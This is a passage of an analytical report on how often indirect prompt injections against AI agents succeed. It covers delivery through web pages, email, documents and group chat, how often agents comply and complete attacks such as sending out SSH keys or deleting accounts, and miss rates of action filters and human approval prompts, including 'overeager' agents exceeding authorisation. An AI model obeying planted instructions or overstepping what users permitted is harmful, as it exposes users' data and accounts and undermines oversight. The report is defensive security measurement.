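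The data from Chen and colleagues also cover places that web archives can't reach. Their final benchmark has 38,675 injections, including 8,432 in the body of a shared document and 3,654 in an email or other message. Some of these are not from real use, because 6,488 of the benchmark's injections come from an older, artificial collection. Even if all 6,488 were in documents and messages, these channels would still account for at least 5,598 of the 32,187 injections from real use, or 17%. Customers or security researchers may have planted some of them in their own files to test the agent, since such tests look just like attacks in such data. Still, documents and messages are clearly not a marginal channel, and a count based on the public web omits them almost entirely.

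### From the opened page to the model's input

When an agent opens a page, its software usually shortens the page before passing it to the model. Depending on the product, the model might receive plain text, HTML, a screenshot, or an outline of the page's headings, links and buttons. Each format discards different parts of the page, and some discard the parts where injections are often placed.

Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. Browsers never display them, and an agent that works from the page's visible text doesn't receive them. Another 2,892 were in comments, metadata and similar parts of the code that browsers don't display either. Only 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When they opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, 236 of the injections were visible, 2,703 were hidden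 by methods such as tiny or white-on-white text, and 1,583 had disappeared. The pages with the remaining 86 could not be loaded.

An agent that relies on screenshots would therefore have seen fewer than 2% of the injections whose visibility Khodayari and colleagues could establish. An agent that passes the server's complete response to the model would have received nearly all of them, if the response fit in the model's input. On the same pages, the two agents' entry rates could differ by a factor of more than 50.

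A benchmark can also skip this stage, even when its injections are real. Chen and colleagues checked that each injection survived conversion into all four formats they used. If one didn't, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, up to three times. This makes sense for comparing detectors, but it means that every injection in the benchmark has an entry rate of 100%. About 30% of the 48,092 real pages that reached this step dropped out, but some did so because the clean copy of the page looked suspicious, so the figure is not the share of injections that conversion destroys. A team can measure that share for its own product with little effort by planting a harmless marker in each part of a page and checking which markers reach the model.

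### How often models follow the injections found on real sites

The delivery rate and the compliance rate must describe the same kind of attack. Khodayari and colleagues make this possible for the public web by also testing the injections they had found. They chose 100 different injections, kept each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. People checked every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

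| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the injection in 4.2% of runs overall and in 8.0% of runs with plain text. Closed models, which are commercial models that can't be downloaded, followed it in 0.6% of runs (5 of 800). Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the other formats help models resist the injection because they preserve clues that the text was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible. Plain text removes these clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

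The rates for HTML code and complete responses are low partly because many runs failed when the page was too long for the model's input. These runs count as unsuccessful attacks, but they don't show that the model resisted, because it never read the page. Leaving them out raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4% and the rate for complete responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Both are still well below the 3.9% for plain text, so the failed runs explain only a small part of the difference, unless attacks in those runs would have been unusually likely to succeed.

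The average for closed models is similarly misleading. They followed almost no injections in the three longer formats, but on plain text every group except small models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. For a company whose agent reads plain text, a figure in that range is a better estimate than the 0.6% average. Even that could be too low for injections that reach the model. If some of the 100 were in HTTP headers, converting the page to plain text would have removed them before they reached the model, and those runs would still have counted as resistance. Multiplying the result by a separate entry rate would then count those failed deliveries twice.

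Very few of these successes would have harmed anyone. The task was to write a summary, the models had no tools to misuse, and following the injection could mean switching to German or adopting an odd style. The test therefore measures compliance with the injections now common on the web. It gives little information about how the same models would respond to a serious attempt to steal data, and the whole search found only 13 such attempts.

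Chen and colleagues found similar rates with more recent agents. They ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks, using their benchmark's injections unchanged, and the attacks succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. Rewriting the injections in response to each agent's behaviour raised these rates greatly, as a later section describes.

Combining a web prevalence figure with an ordinary benchmark rate would be misleading. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Multiplying that rate by the prevalence of 8 per million gives almost 4 successful injections per million pages. Using the 0.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for closed models gives 0.05, more than 70 times lower. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but much of the gap probably exists because AgentDojo's researchers wrote their attack to work, while most people who put injections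 on websites did not test them.

### Attackers who choose their victim

The rates so far apply to malicious text left where any agent might come across it. An attacker who can write to a particular person's inbox or company files can put the text somewhere the agent may look. Delivery then depends on whether the agent retrieves that text from among everything else there.

If the agent finds documents by searching, how often malicious text reaches the model depends almost entirely on whether the attacker has optimised the text for the query. Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it was among the five best matches. Ordinary malicious text never was in 1,100 queries, so its true rate is probably below 0.3%. Optimised text nearly always was, and even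 in the two hardest collections it usually came up more than 80% of the time.

The size of the collection made no visible difference, so a company can't assume that millions of good documents will keep a bad one from being retrieved. Attacks were harder when the malicious text had to compete with documents that answered the query well. They were also less reliable when Chang and colleagues prepared the text for one search model and tried it on another, and in one pairing the rate was only 10%. An attacker who doesn't know which search model the victim's system uses may therefore do much worse than the headline result.

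Each extreme holds only under specific conditions. The zero applies to malicious text that is in its own document and unrelated to the query. An instruction added to a document that employees already look up will be retrieved whenever that document is. The near-certain result assumes that the user asks the question the attacker prepared for. If 30% of the targeted employees ask about travel expenses while the planted text is in place, and the search returns it 95% of the time, the delivery rate is 0.3 × 0.95, or about 29%.

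An agent that reads messages in order of arrival doesn't have to search for them. Summarising new mail is an ordinary use of an email assistant, and anyone who knows the address can send the latest email, so a delivery rate close to 100% is realistic for messages that get past the spam filter. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests in which the malicious text was in the latest email and the user asked about the latest email, since this guarantees delivery. They are right that such a test can't be applied to systems that search, but it is realistic for an assistant that summarises new mail. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can sometimes influence Google's office assistant through its data sources without any direct input from the user.

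A prepared attacker can also get malicious content retrieved by a search without much difficulty. In another test by Chang and colleagues, the user asked a general question about a common topic, and the mailbox already held many legitimate emails on that topic. One malicious email was enough to make a GPT-4o system send out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in over 80% of trials. That figure counts only trials in which delivery, compliance and completion all succeeded, so the delivery rate must also have been over 80%.

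| How the text reaches the agent | Delivery |
|---|---|
| Untargeted injection on a public web page | About 8 per million pages, before adjusting for which pages agents visit and what they read |
| Unrelated malicious text in a searched collection | 0 of 1,100 queries |
| Text optimised for the user's query | Almost 100% in most collections, usually over 80% in the hardest two |
| Email to someone whose assistant reads all new mail | Close to the share that gets past the spam filter |

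The first row also has a different denominator from the others. One injection on a public page might reach no agents or thousands, so it has no natural probability of delivery. It is more useful to count exposures per session, which leads directly to an incident rate. If 8 pages per million contain injections, an agent that opens 20 pages per session would open an affected page in about 160 of every million sessions. The confirmed cases suggest that no more than one session in six million would open a page with an injection meant to steal data. A targeted email has a delivery probability because it is a single attempt against a known person. If half of such emails get past the spam filter and the assistant reads every one that gets through, a million emails produce 500,000 exposures.

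A company needs one estimate of the delivery rate for injections that its agents come across by chance and another for attacks aimed at its users. The two rates differ by several orders of magnitude, so an average would describe neither. The second estimate also requires the number of targeted attacks that people launch, which a scan of the public web cannot provide.

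## From following an instruction to completing the attack

An agent that complies with an injection may still fail to complete the attack, because many attacks take several steps. To take over an account, for example, it may have to open the settings page, replace the user's email address with the attacker's and save the change. It can fail at any step by getting lost or going back to the user's task.

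Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and completion separately in *WASP*. They ran web agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker could only write issues, posts and comments, as any user of those sites can. The 84 test cases combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project, with two user tasks per site and two kinds of injection. A language model read the log of each run and judged whether the injection had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checked whether the site had ended up as the attacker wanted. Across 13 combinations of model, software and defence, the injections diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%.

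Evtimov and colleagues went through one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand to find out where the attacks stopped. In nearly half of the runs, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. After that it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on something irrelevant while still pursuing the attacker's goal in its written reasoning. They concluded that the agents' limited ability was the main obstacle for the attacker, and called this "security through incompetence".

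The choice of tasks made this protection look strong. The user tasks were deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, whereas most of the attacker's goals took several steps. With no attack present, the agents solved only 2% to 21% of ordinary tasks from the same two sites. They would probably have failed at most tasks with as many steps as the attacker's, even if the user had requested them.

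Lack of skill protects users only until agents improve, because an agent needs the same skills to change a setting for an attacker as for its user. Signs of this were already visible in 2025. In the same software, the injections diverted GPT-4o-mini in 45 cases, but it completed none of the attacks. They diverted o1, a more capable model, in 72 cases, and it completed 14 attacks.

This protection almost disappears in some later tests. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) introduces 78 tasks in which the attacker tries to swap one value inside the user's own task, for example a colleague's email address for a lookalike. An agent that accepts the false value completes the attack by doing its normal job well. Without added defenses, an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna completed the user's version in 60% of the tasks and the attacker's in 38%, and completed neither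 version in about one of the 78 tasks.

Better agents may also refuse more often, so they are not necessarily at greater risk overall. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest cases to two newer models. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every user task, so lack of skill can't explain its resistance. With only ten cases, though, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two emails from lookalike senders and sent a sales report to the impostor.

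### What a scorer has to check

Measuring compliance requires a clear sign that the agent has begun to work for the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues had a language model judge this from the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so an agent that planned to obey but then did nothing useful could count as diverted. The benchmark in *ANGLER* instead records whether the agent clicks a button or link that the attacker has added to the page. This requires no judge, but a click is weak evidence of compliance, because an agent may also click through a pop-up to return to its task.

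To judge whether an attack was completed, the scorer should inspect the website or account and ignore the agent's own report. In *ANGLER*, programs check that the attacker's goal is not already met at the start and that it is met at the end. This check misses harm that is reversed before the end. If an agent made a private file public and then hid it again, the attack would count as a failure, although someone might have copied the file in between. "Success" also covers very different outcomes. For 108 of the 326 attacker goals, the agent only has to finish on a particular page, whereas 55 involve a transaction.

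Agents also make harmful mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so the scorer has to establish whether the attack caused the harm. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, ran every task both with and without the attack, keeping the goal, tools and starting data the same. They also checked the actions each agent claimed to have taken against its tool records. The same language model ran the agents and decided the cases that needed judgement, such as whether an agent had accepted a false claim as an authorisation. A false approval that fooled the agent might therefore have fooled the judge too.

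An unfinished attack can still disrupt the user's task. The attacks in *ANGLER* lowered the share of user tasks that agents completed from 61.9% to 44.4%, even though only 20.4% of the attacks succeeded. An estimate that counts only completed attacks leaves out this disruption.

### Why agents stop halfway

In newer benchmarks, too, agents take the first step of an attack far more often than they complete it. *ANGLER* tested eight models on simulated versions of nine websites. Pop-ups got the agent to click in 52.4% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 17.1%.

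Long goals may be part of the reason. About nine in ten of the attacker's goals on the simulated Walmart and Skyscanner sites took at least ten actions. Averaged over the eight models and all types of attack, 13.5% of attacks succeeded on Walmart and 12.8% on Skyscanner, compared with 14.4% to 29.1% on the other seven sites. Headspace, a meditation site, doesn't fit the pattern well, because most of its goals were shorter but only 14.4% of attacks there succeeded.

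Sometimes an agent abandons an attack that it could have finished. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacker goals on a simulated forum, with five runs per goal. GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of the 15 runs and completed it in 7. Most of the gap came from one goal, deleting the user's account, which GPT-4o began to pursue in all five runs but completed in only one. GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's goal in only 10 runs but completed it in all 10. GPT-4o therefore looks more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 when measured by compliance but less vulnerable when measured by completion, although 15 runs are too few to be sure of either ranking.

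The software around the model also matters. Syros and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two agent programs on Gitea, a site for software projects, again with 15 runs each. In BrowserUse, where one model both plans and acts, GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 11 runs and completed it in 3. In Agent-E, it adopted the goal in 9 runs and completed it in 7. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that controls the browser, and the planner is told only whether each step succeeded. Syros and colleagues suggest that the planner therefore can't detect when an attack has taken over the browser component.

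In a system of several agents, a later agent may stop an attack that an earlier one let through. Liu and colleagues studied agents that pass work to each other through a shared protocol, a set of rules for finding other agents and exchanging messages. Their attacker is a legitimate participant that misuses what it is allowed to publish, unlike an outsider who plants text on a web page. In one task, a coordinating agent asks a service whether a batch of payments has been approved, and a second agent uses the answer to decide whether to prepare the payments. The attacker misdescribes its own service so that the coordinator will ask it instead of the real one. If the coordinator does, the attack has succeeded locally, but it has a consequence only if the second agent believes the false answer and marks the payments as ready.

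Liu and colleagues ran 975 such tasks with three models. The local success rate was often above 90%. The share of local successes that led to a consequence ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the protocol, attack type and model. These shares exclude attacks that failed locally, so they are not end-to-end rates.

Ranking attacks by local success can put them in the wrong order. With the model GLM-5.2 and the ANP protocol, attacks that supplied false content succeeded locally in 97.3% of tasks, but only 7.1% of those successes had a consequence, or about 7% of all tasks. Attacks that misdirected messages succeeded locally in only 66.7% of tasks, but every success had a consequence, so they had consequences nearly ten times as often. Liu and colleagues found that later agents often checked a claim before relying on it but rarely corrected a message that had gone to the wrong recipient.

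### Low rates that come from weak tests

Completion can also look rare because the test's attacks are weak. Syros and colleagues built an automated attacker that observes how an agent behaves and revises attacks that fail. They compared its attacks with the fixed template from *WASP* on the same goals, with ten runs on each of three websites. The template succeeded in 6 of 30 runs (20%) and the revised attacks in 26 (86.7%). The agents were able to complete these goals, so they looked safe against the template mainly because it was a weak attack.

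The 86.7% rate can't be taken as typical because, for this comparison, Syros and colleagues chose goals that their tool had already achieved. In their main test of GPT-4o, which covered 11 goals with five runs each, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 18 of 55 runs, or 33%. Success varied widely by goal. An attack that stole the user's password worked in four of five runs. In another attack, which required filling in a long form, the agent started in four of five runs but never finished.

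A benchmark's attacks can also become too easy to resist as models change. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, found that the original *WASP* attacks no longer succeeded against recent models. But they noticed that the agent could do the user's task, posting a predetermined comment on an issue, without reading the issue's description, which contained the injection. They changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description. They also made the injections less conspicuous and had a language model rewrite some of them.

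In the rebuilt test, Claude Sonnet 4 completed the attacker's goal in 17% of cases, or about two of the 12 goals. Nikolić and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, since stronger attacks might do better. The near-zero rate on the old version was therefore poor evidence of resistance. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from making the agent read the text.

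Seip and colleagues adapted 42 *WASP* tasks by varying how far the agent had to navigate to carry out the injected instruction and adding a goal that the agent meets as soon as it opens the attacker's link. Some attacks therefore took very little work to complete, but the agents could still do the user's task without reading the injection. Attacks succeeded on 2 of the 42 tasks (4.8%) against an agent running Qwen3.8-27B and on 3 (7.1%) against one running GPT-5.6-Luna.

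Attacks succeeded much more often against the same agents on 65 other tasks, where the injection was mixed in with instructions that the agent needed. The success rate was 46.2% against Qwen and 38.5% against GPT-5.6-Luna. Reducing the work was apparently not enough to make an attack succeed if the agent had no reason to pay attention to the text. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. The rates for the two models are not directly comparable, because an attack on Qwen counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6-Luna had only one run per task.

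### Attacks through live accounts

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, moved the test closer to a deployed product. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's messages, email and files, on a virtual machine and connected it to real services through test accounts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent followed the instruction and also completed the harmful action, such as transferring cryptocurrency or sending out protected information. These are the success rates for their 169 cases:

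| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web notes (GitHub Gists) | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
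| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of channels. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18 attacks, 15 of them through group chat. Without group chat, its rate would be 3 of 154, or 1.9%. If all five channels had equal weight, the rate would be about 30%. For a company whose agent reads email but never joins a group chat, the email row is a better starting point than the total.

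The rate in group chat is probably high because of how the text reaches the model. In this deployment, messages from unverified participants became part of the agent's conversation, while emails arrived as the output of a tool. A model that tends to resist instructions in tool output may still follow a message that appears to belong to the conversation. If so, the 100% rate mostly reflects how the software presents group messages, which a developer could change without changing the model. The sample is also small. For any one model, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

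Using live accounts doesn't raise the rate by itself, since four of the five models completed none of the 50 attacks in public web notes. Zhao and colleagues don't report separately how many attacks the agent started but did not finish, so we can't tell from their results whether group chat makes agents more likely to obey, more likely to finish, or both.

### Why no fixed conversion factor works

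If a constant share of started attacks finished, an analyst could estimate the completion rate by multiplying the compliance rate, which is often easier to measure, by that share. If the share were always one third, a compliance rate of 30% would mean a completion rate of 10%.

*ANGLER* reports pop-up results that can test this idea. Across all eight models, the success rate was 33% of the click rate (17.1% versus 52.4%). Qwen3-VL clicked in 69.2% of cases, so this factor predicts a success rate of 23%, but the actual rate was 8.0%. GLM-5V-Turbo clicked in 63.1% of cases, which predicts 21%, but the actual rate was 37.9%. The factor is almost three times the correct value for Qwen3-VL and about half the correct value for GLM-5V-Turbo, even though the benchmark, attack type and agent software are the same.

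Across the tests in this section, the share runs from nothing to everything:

| Agent and attack | Started | Finished | Finished as a share of started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, posts on GitLab and Reddit | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| o1, same attacks and software | 86% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL, pop-ups | 69% | 8% | 12% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo, pop-ups | 63% | 38% | 60% |
| GPT-4o in BrowserUse, attacks on Gitea | 73% | 20% | 27% |
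| GPT-4o in Agent-E, attacks on Gitea | 60% | 47% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, false content from another agent | 97% | About 7% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2, misdirected messages between agents | 67% | About 67% | 100% |

This spread comes partly from different definitions of "started", which range from a single click to a full change of plan. But the share also varies widely under the same definition. Using a separate factor for each model would not solve the problem either. Of the three models Liu and colleagues tested, GLM-5.2 had the highest average share of local successes that led to a consequence, at 87.9%, but the lowest share for false content sent through ANP.

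A defence can change compliance and completion by different amounts. When Evtimov and colleagues moved the instructions describing what o1 can do from the "system" message to the "developer" message, diverted runs fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. If completed attacks were a fixed fraction of diverted runs, they would have fallen to nine or ten. The change seems to have stopped mainly attacks that would have failed anyway.

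A guard can also lower the share of local successes that have a consequence. Liu and colleagues tested one that checks whether a message has the authority for what an agent is about to do with it. On finance tasks, it lowered the average local success rate from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of local successes with a consequence from 65.5% to 31.2%. An analyst who measured the new local rate but kept the old share would overestimate the remaining harm by a factor of about two. For false content sent through ANP, the guard lowered local success only from 100% to 92.9%, so it would have looked nearly useless in a test of local success alone, but the share with a consequence fell from 13.3% to zero. That fall is weak evidence because this group had only 15 tasks, and 13.3% is two of them.

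It is safest to measure completion directly, using the agent, tools, channel and attacker goals that the estimate covers. If only a compliance rate is available, it can serve as an upper limit on completion for the same attacks, provided that the test detects every way the agent can start carrying them out. Otherwise, completion can exceed the measured compliance rate. In one group of attacks in *ANGLER*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked the attacker's button, but 2.2% of the attacks still succeeded, presumably because the agent reached the goal by another route.

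## Filters and user approval: how much they stop in practice

Even when an agent would complete an attack, a filter may block the action or the user may refuse it. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that a filter or reviewer lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it stops. The miss rate is the probability that an attack passes this stage, so it goes into the product of stage rates. But it means little without the false alarm rate, because a filter can achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

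The best-documented filter is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally needed the user's approval to do either. In its newer *auto mode*, a language model instead reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower one that reasons about whatever the fast check flagged.

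The second step reduces the filter's false alarms but makes it miss more harmful actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 that overstep its instructions. The fast check alone would stop about nine of the 10, along with 850 harmless actions. Both steps together would stop about eight, along with only 40 harmless actions. Anthropic chose to use both steps, though a bank might reasonably choose the fast check alone.

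### One filter, several miss rates

Anthropic also tested the filter on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, such as uploading sensitive files to an outside server, and it missed 5.7% of them. The difference between this rate and the 17% for the 52 real cases doesn't isolate the gap between the laboratory and reality, because the two sets also contain different kinds of harm. The real cases are "overeager" actions, in which an agent that was trying to help did more than the user had authorised, for instance by deleting too much.

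OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act without asking. A filter called Auto-review judges requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the filter missed 0.7% of prompt injections and 9.7% of overeager actions. Both test sets were synthetic, so the kind of harm can make a large difference to the miss rate by itself.

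A plausible reason is that sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong in almost any session, while deleting a project branch is fine if the user asked for it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

A filter's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates for each kind of harmful action, weighted by how common each kind is. With Anthropic's two figures, a test set of 90% theft and 10% overeager actions would give a miss rate of 6.8%. Reversing the proportions would give 15.9% for the same filter. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers three categories of attack. It rises to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues add others, including destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block, and their researchers often agreed with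 the filter, so part of the rise comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful.

The results for Claude Code's auto mode vary even more:

| What the filter had to catch | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft (March 2026) | 5.7% |
| Attacks by an outside red team, after improvements to the filter | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from a study of human testers | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (March 2026) | 17% |
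| Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions that the filter checked | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting all actions | 81.0% |

The red team was Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the filter's weaknesses. The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk level was not. The false alarm rate was also high, at 31.9%, so the filter was not simply too lenient. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload.

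The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew those cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

### What the filter never checks

A filter can stop only the actions it checks. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check. If about 36% of the harmful actions went unchecked, the total miss rate is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.703, or 81%, which matches their result. A published miss rate may cover all harmful actions or only the checked ones, and an analyst who has only the rate for checked actions needs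 the unchecked share to calculate the total.

Actions that skip review can still be contained by other safeguards. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use, Auto-review examined 720 of 10,000 actions, but the other 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, which limits the damage they can do.

A filter's miss rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per attack. An attack that needs several harmful actions gives the filter several chances to catch it, so the miss rate per attack can be lower than the miss rate per action. In one of OpenAI's tests, a run counts as caught if the filter would reject any action in it, and the miss rate was 3.9%. If the other stages in an estimate count attacks, the filter's miss rate should also be per attack.

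Some filters warn the agent instead of blocking text. Auto mode also scans incoming text, such as web pages, and when it finds a likely injection, it adds a warning and passes the text on to the agent. The warning can only help by making the agent less likely to comply with the injection, so it is simplest to measure compliance with the scanner on and not include a separate factor for the scanner.

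### Testing the model and the filter together

None of these miss rates comes from attacks that had already won over the agent, which are the only ones a filter on outgoing actions needs to stop. The security evaluator Trajectory Labs came closer in July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection ten times each. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results:

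| Agent | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Zero failures in 72 scenarios is very weak evidence that the filter works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The result is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% of scenarios.

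The Codex results are more informative about filtering. Attacks succeeded 31% as often with Auto-review as without it, far above the filter's 0.7% miss rate on synthetic injections. The attacks that persuade one model may also be the ones that look most legitimate to a second, and Auto-review doesn't see actions inside the sandbox. However, the comparison is between two whole modes of the product, so the 31% doesn't isolate Auto-review's miss rate. OpenAI also released a new version of the filter shortly before Anthropic published the results.

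Trajectory Labs used the same in-house software to connect both products to the browser. This made the comparison fairer but left out the safeguards built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as measuring the underlying model, not all the safeguards a deployment might have. A company whose staff use one of those extensions can't take 5.83%, or zero, as its own rate.

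### How often people refuse a dangerous request

Anthropic also measured how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a miss rate of 86.4%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. Estimating how well the two work together also requires knowing how often both missed the same command, which the next section covers.

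With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% only within a range of about 12% to 16%. A larger source of uncertainty is how closely the study resembles real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

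Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different commands shown to different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that auto mode would replace manual approval for most users. The article gives no false alarm rate for the testers.

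Two independent studies found that people did better, though still not well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged six harmless and six harmful requests. In one harmful case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injection had made it copy the raw invoices into the file. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

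| Study and type of prompt | People | Harmful requests | Approved harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 86.4% | Not given |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 5.9% |

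Harmful requests were much more common in the two independent studies, and people who see them often have reason to check more carefully. In everyday use, such requests are probably even rarer than one per session. For an agent that asks a programmer dozens of routine questions, 86% is therefore a more realistic starting point than 40% or 55%, although the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

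Human miss rates, like those of filters, depend on the mix of requests. Yan's study involved no attacker and counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, which is a looser standard than harm. In the study, 20.6% of people let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many of those who allowed the call may have wanted it.

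The design of the approval prompt affects how many harmful requests users approve. Hossain and colleagues found that the approval rate for these requests fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Explaining the combined effect of those steps lowered the rate to 24.2%, but this last drop could be chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the most informative one. Users may not spend that long on each decision if a product asks for approval dozens of times a day.

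### Habit and warnings

Evidence from real work fits the decline that Anthropic saw within sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the study doesn't establish how many of the approved changes were bad, and some reviewers may have correctly learned that most were fine. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

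Asking users less often may not solve the problem. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. When the agent asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. The comparison is loose because the group with standing rules saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited part of that group separately.

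Warnings make users somewhat more likely to notice an attack. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, such as choosing a job candidate when one CV contained a hidden instruction. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of those who had seen only a notice at the start said yes or were unsure, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Even with the alert, only 17.2% could say what was wrong.

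These rates of noticing probably overstate how many attacks users would stop, because a person who notices something odd may still carry on. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the ranking of the groups is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Some warnings also backfired. People who missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

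### Why a 97% approval rate is not a miss rate

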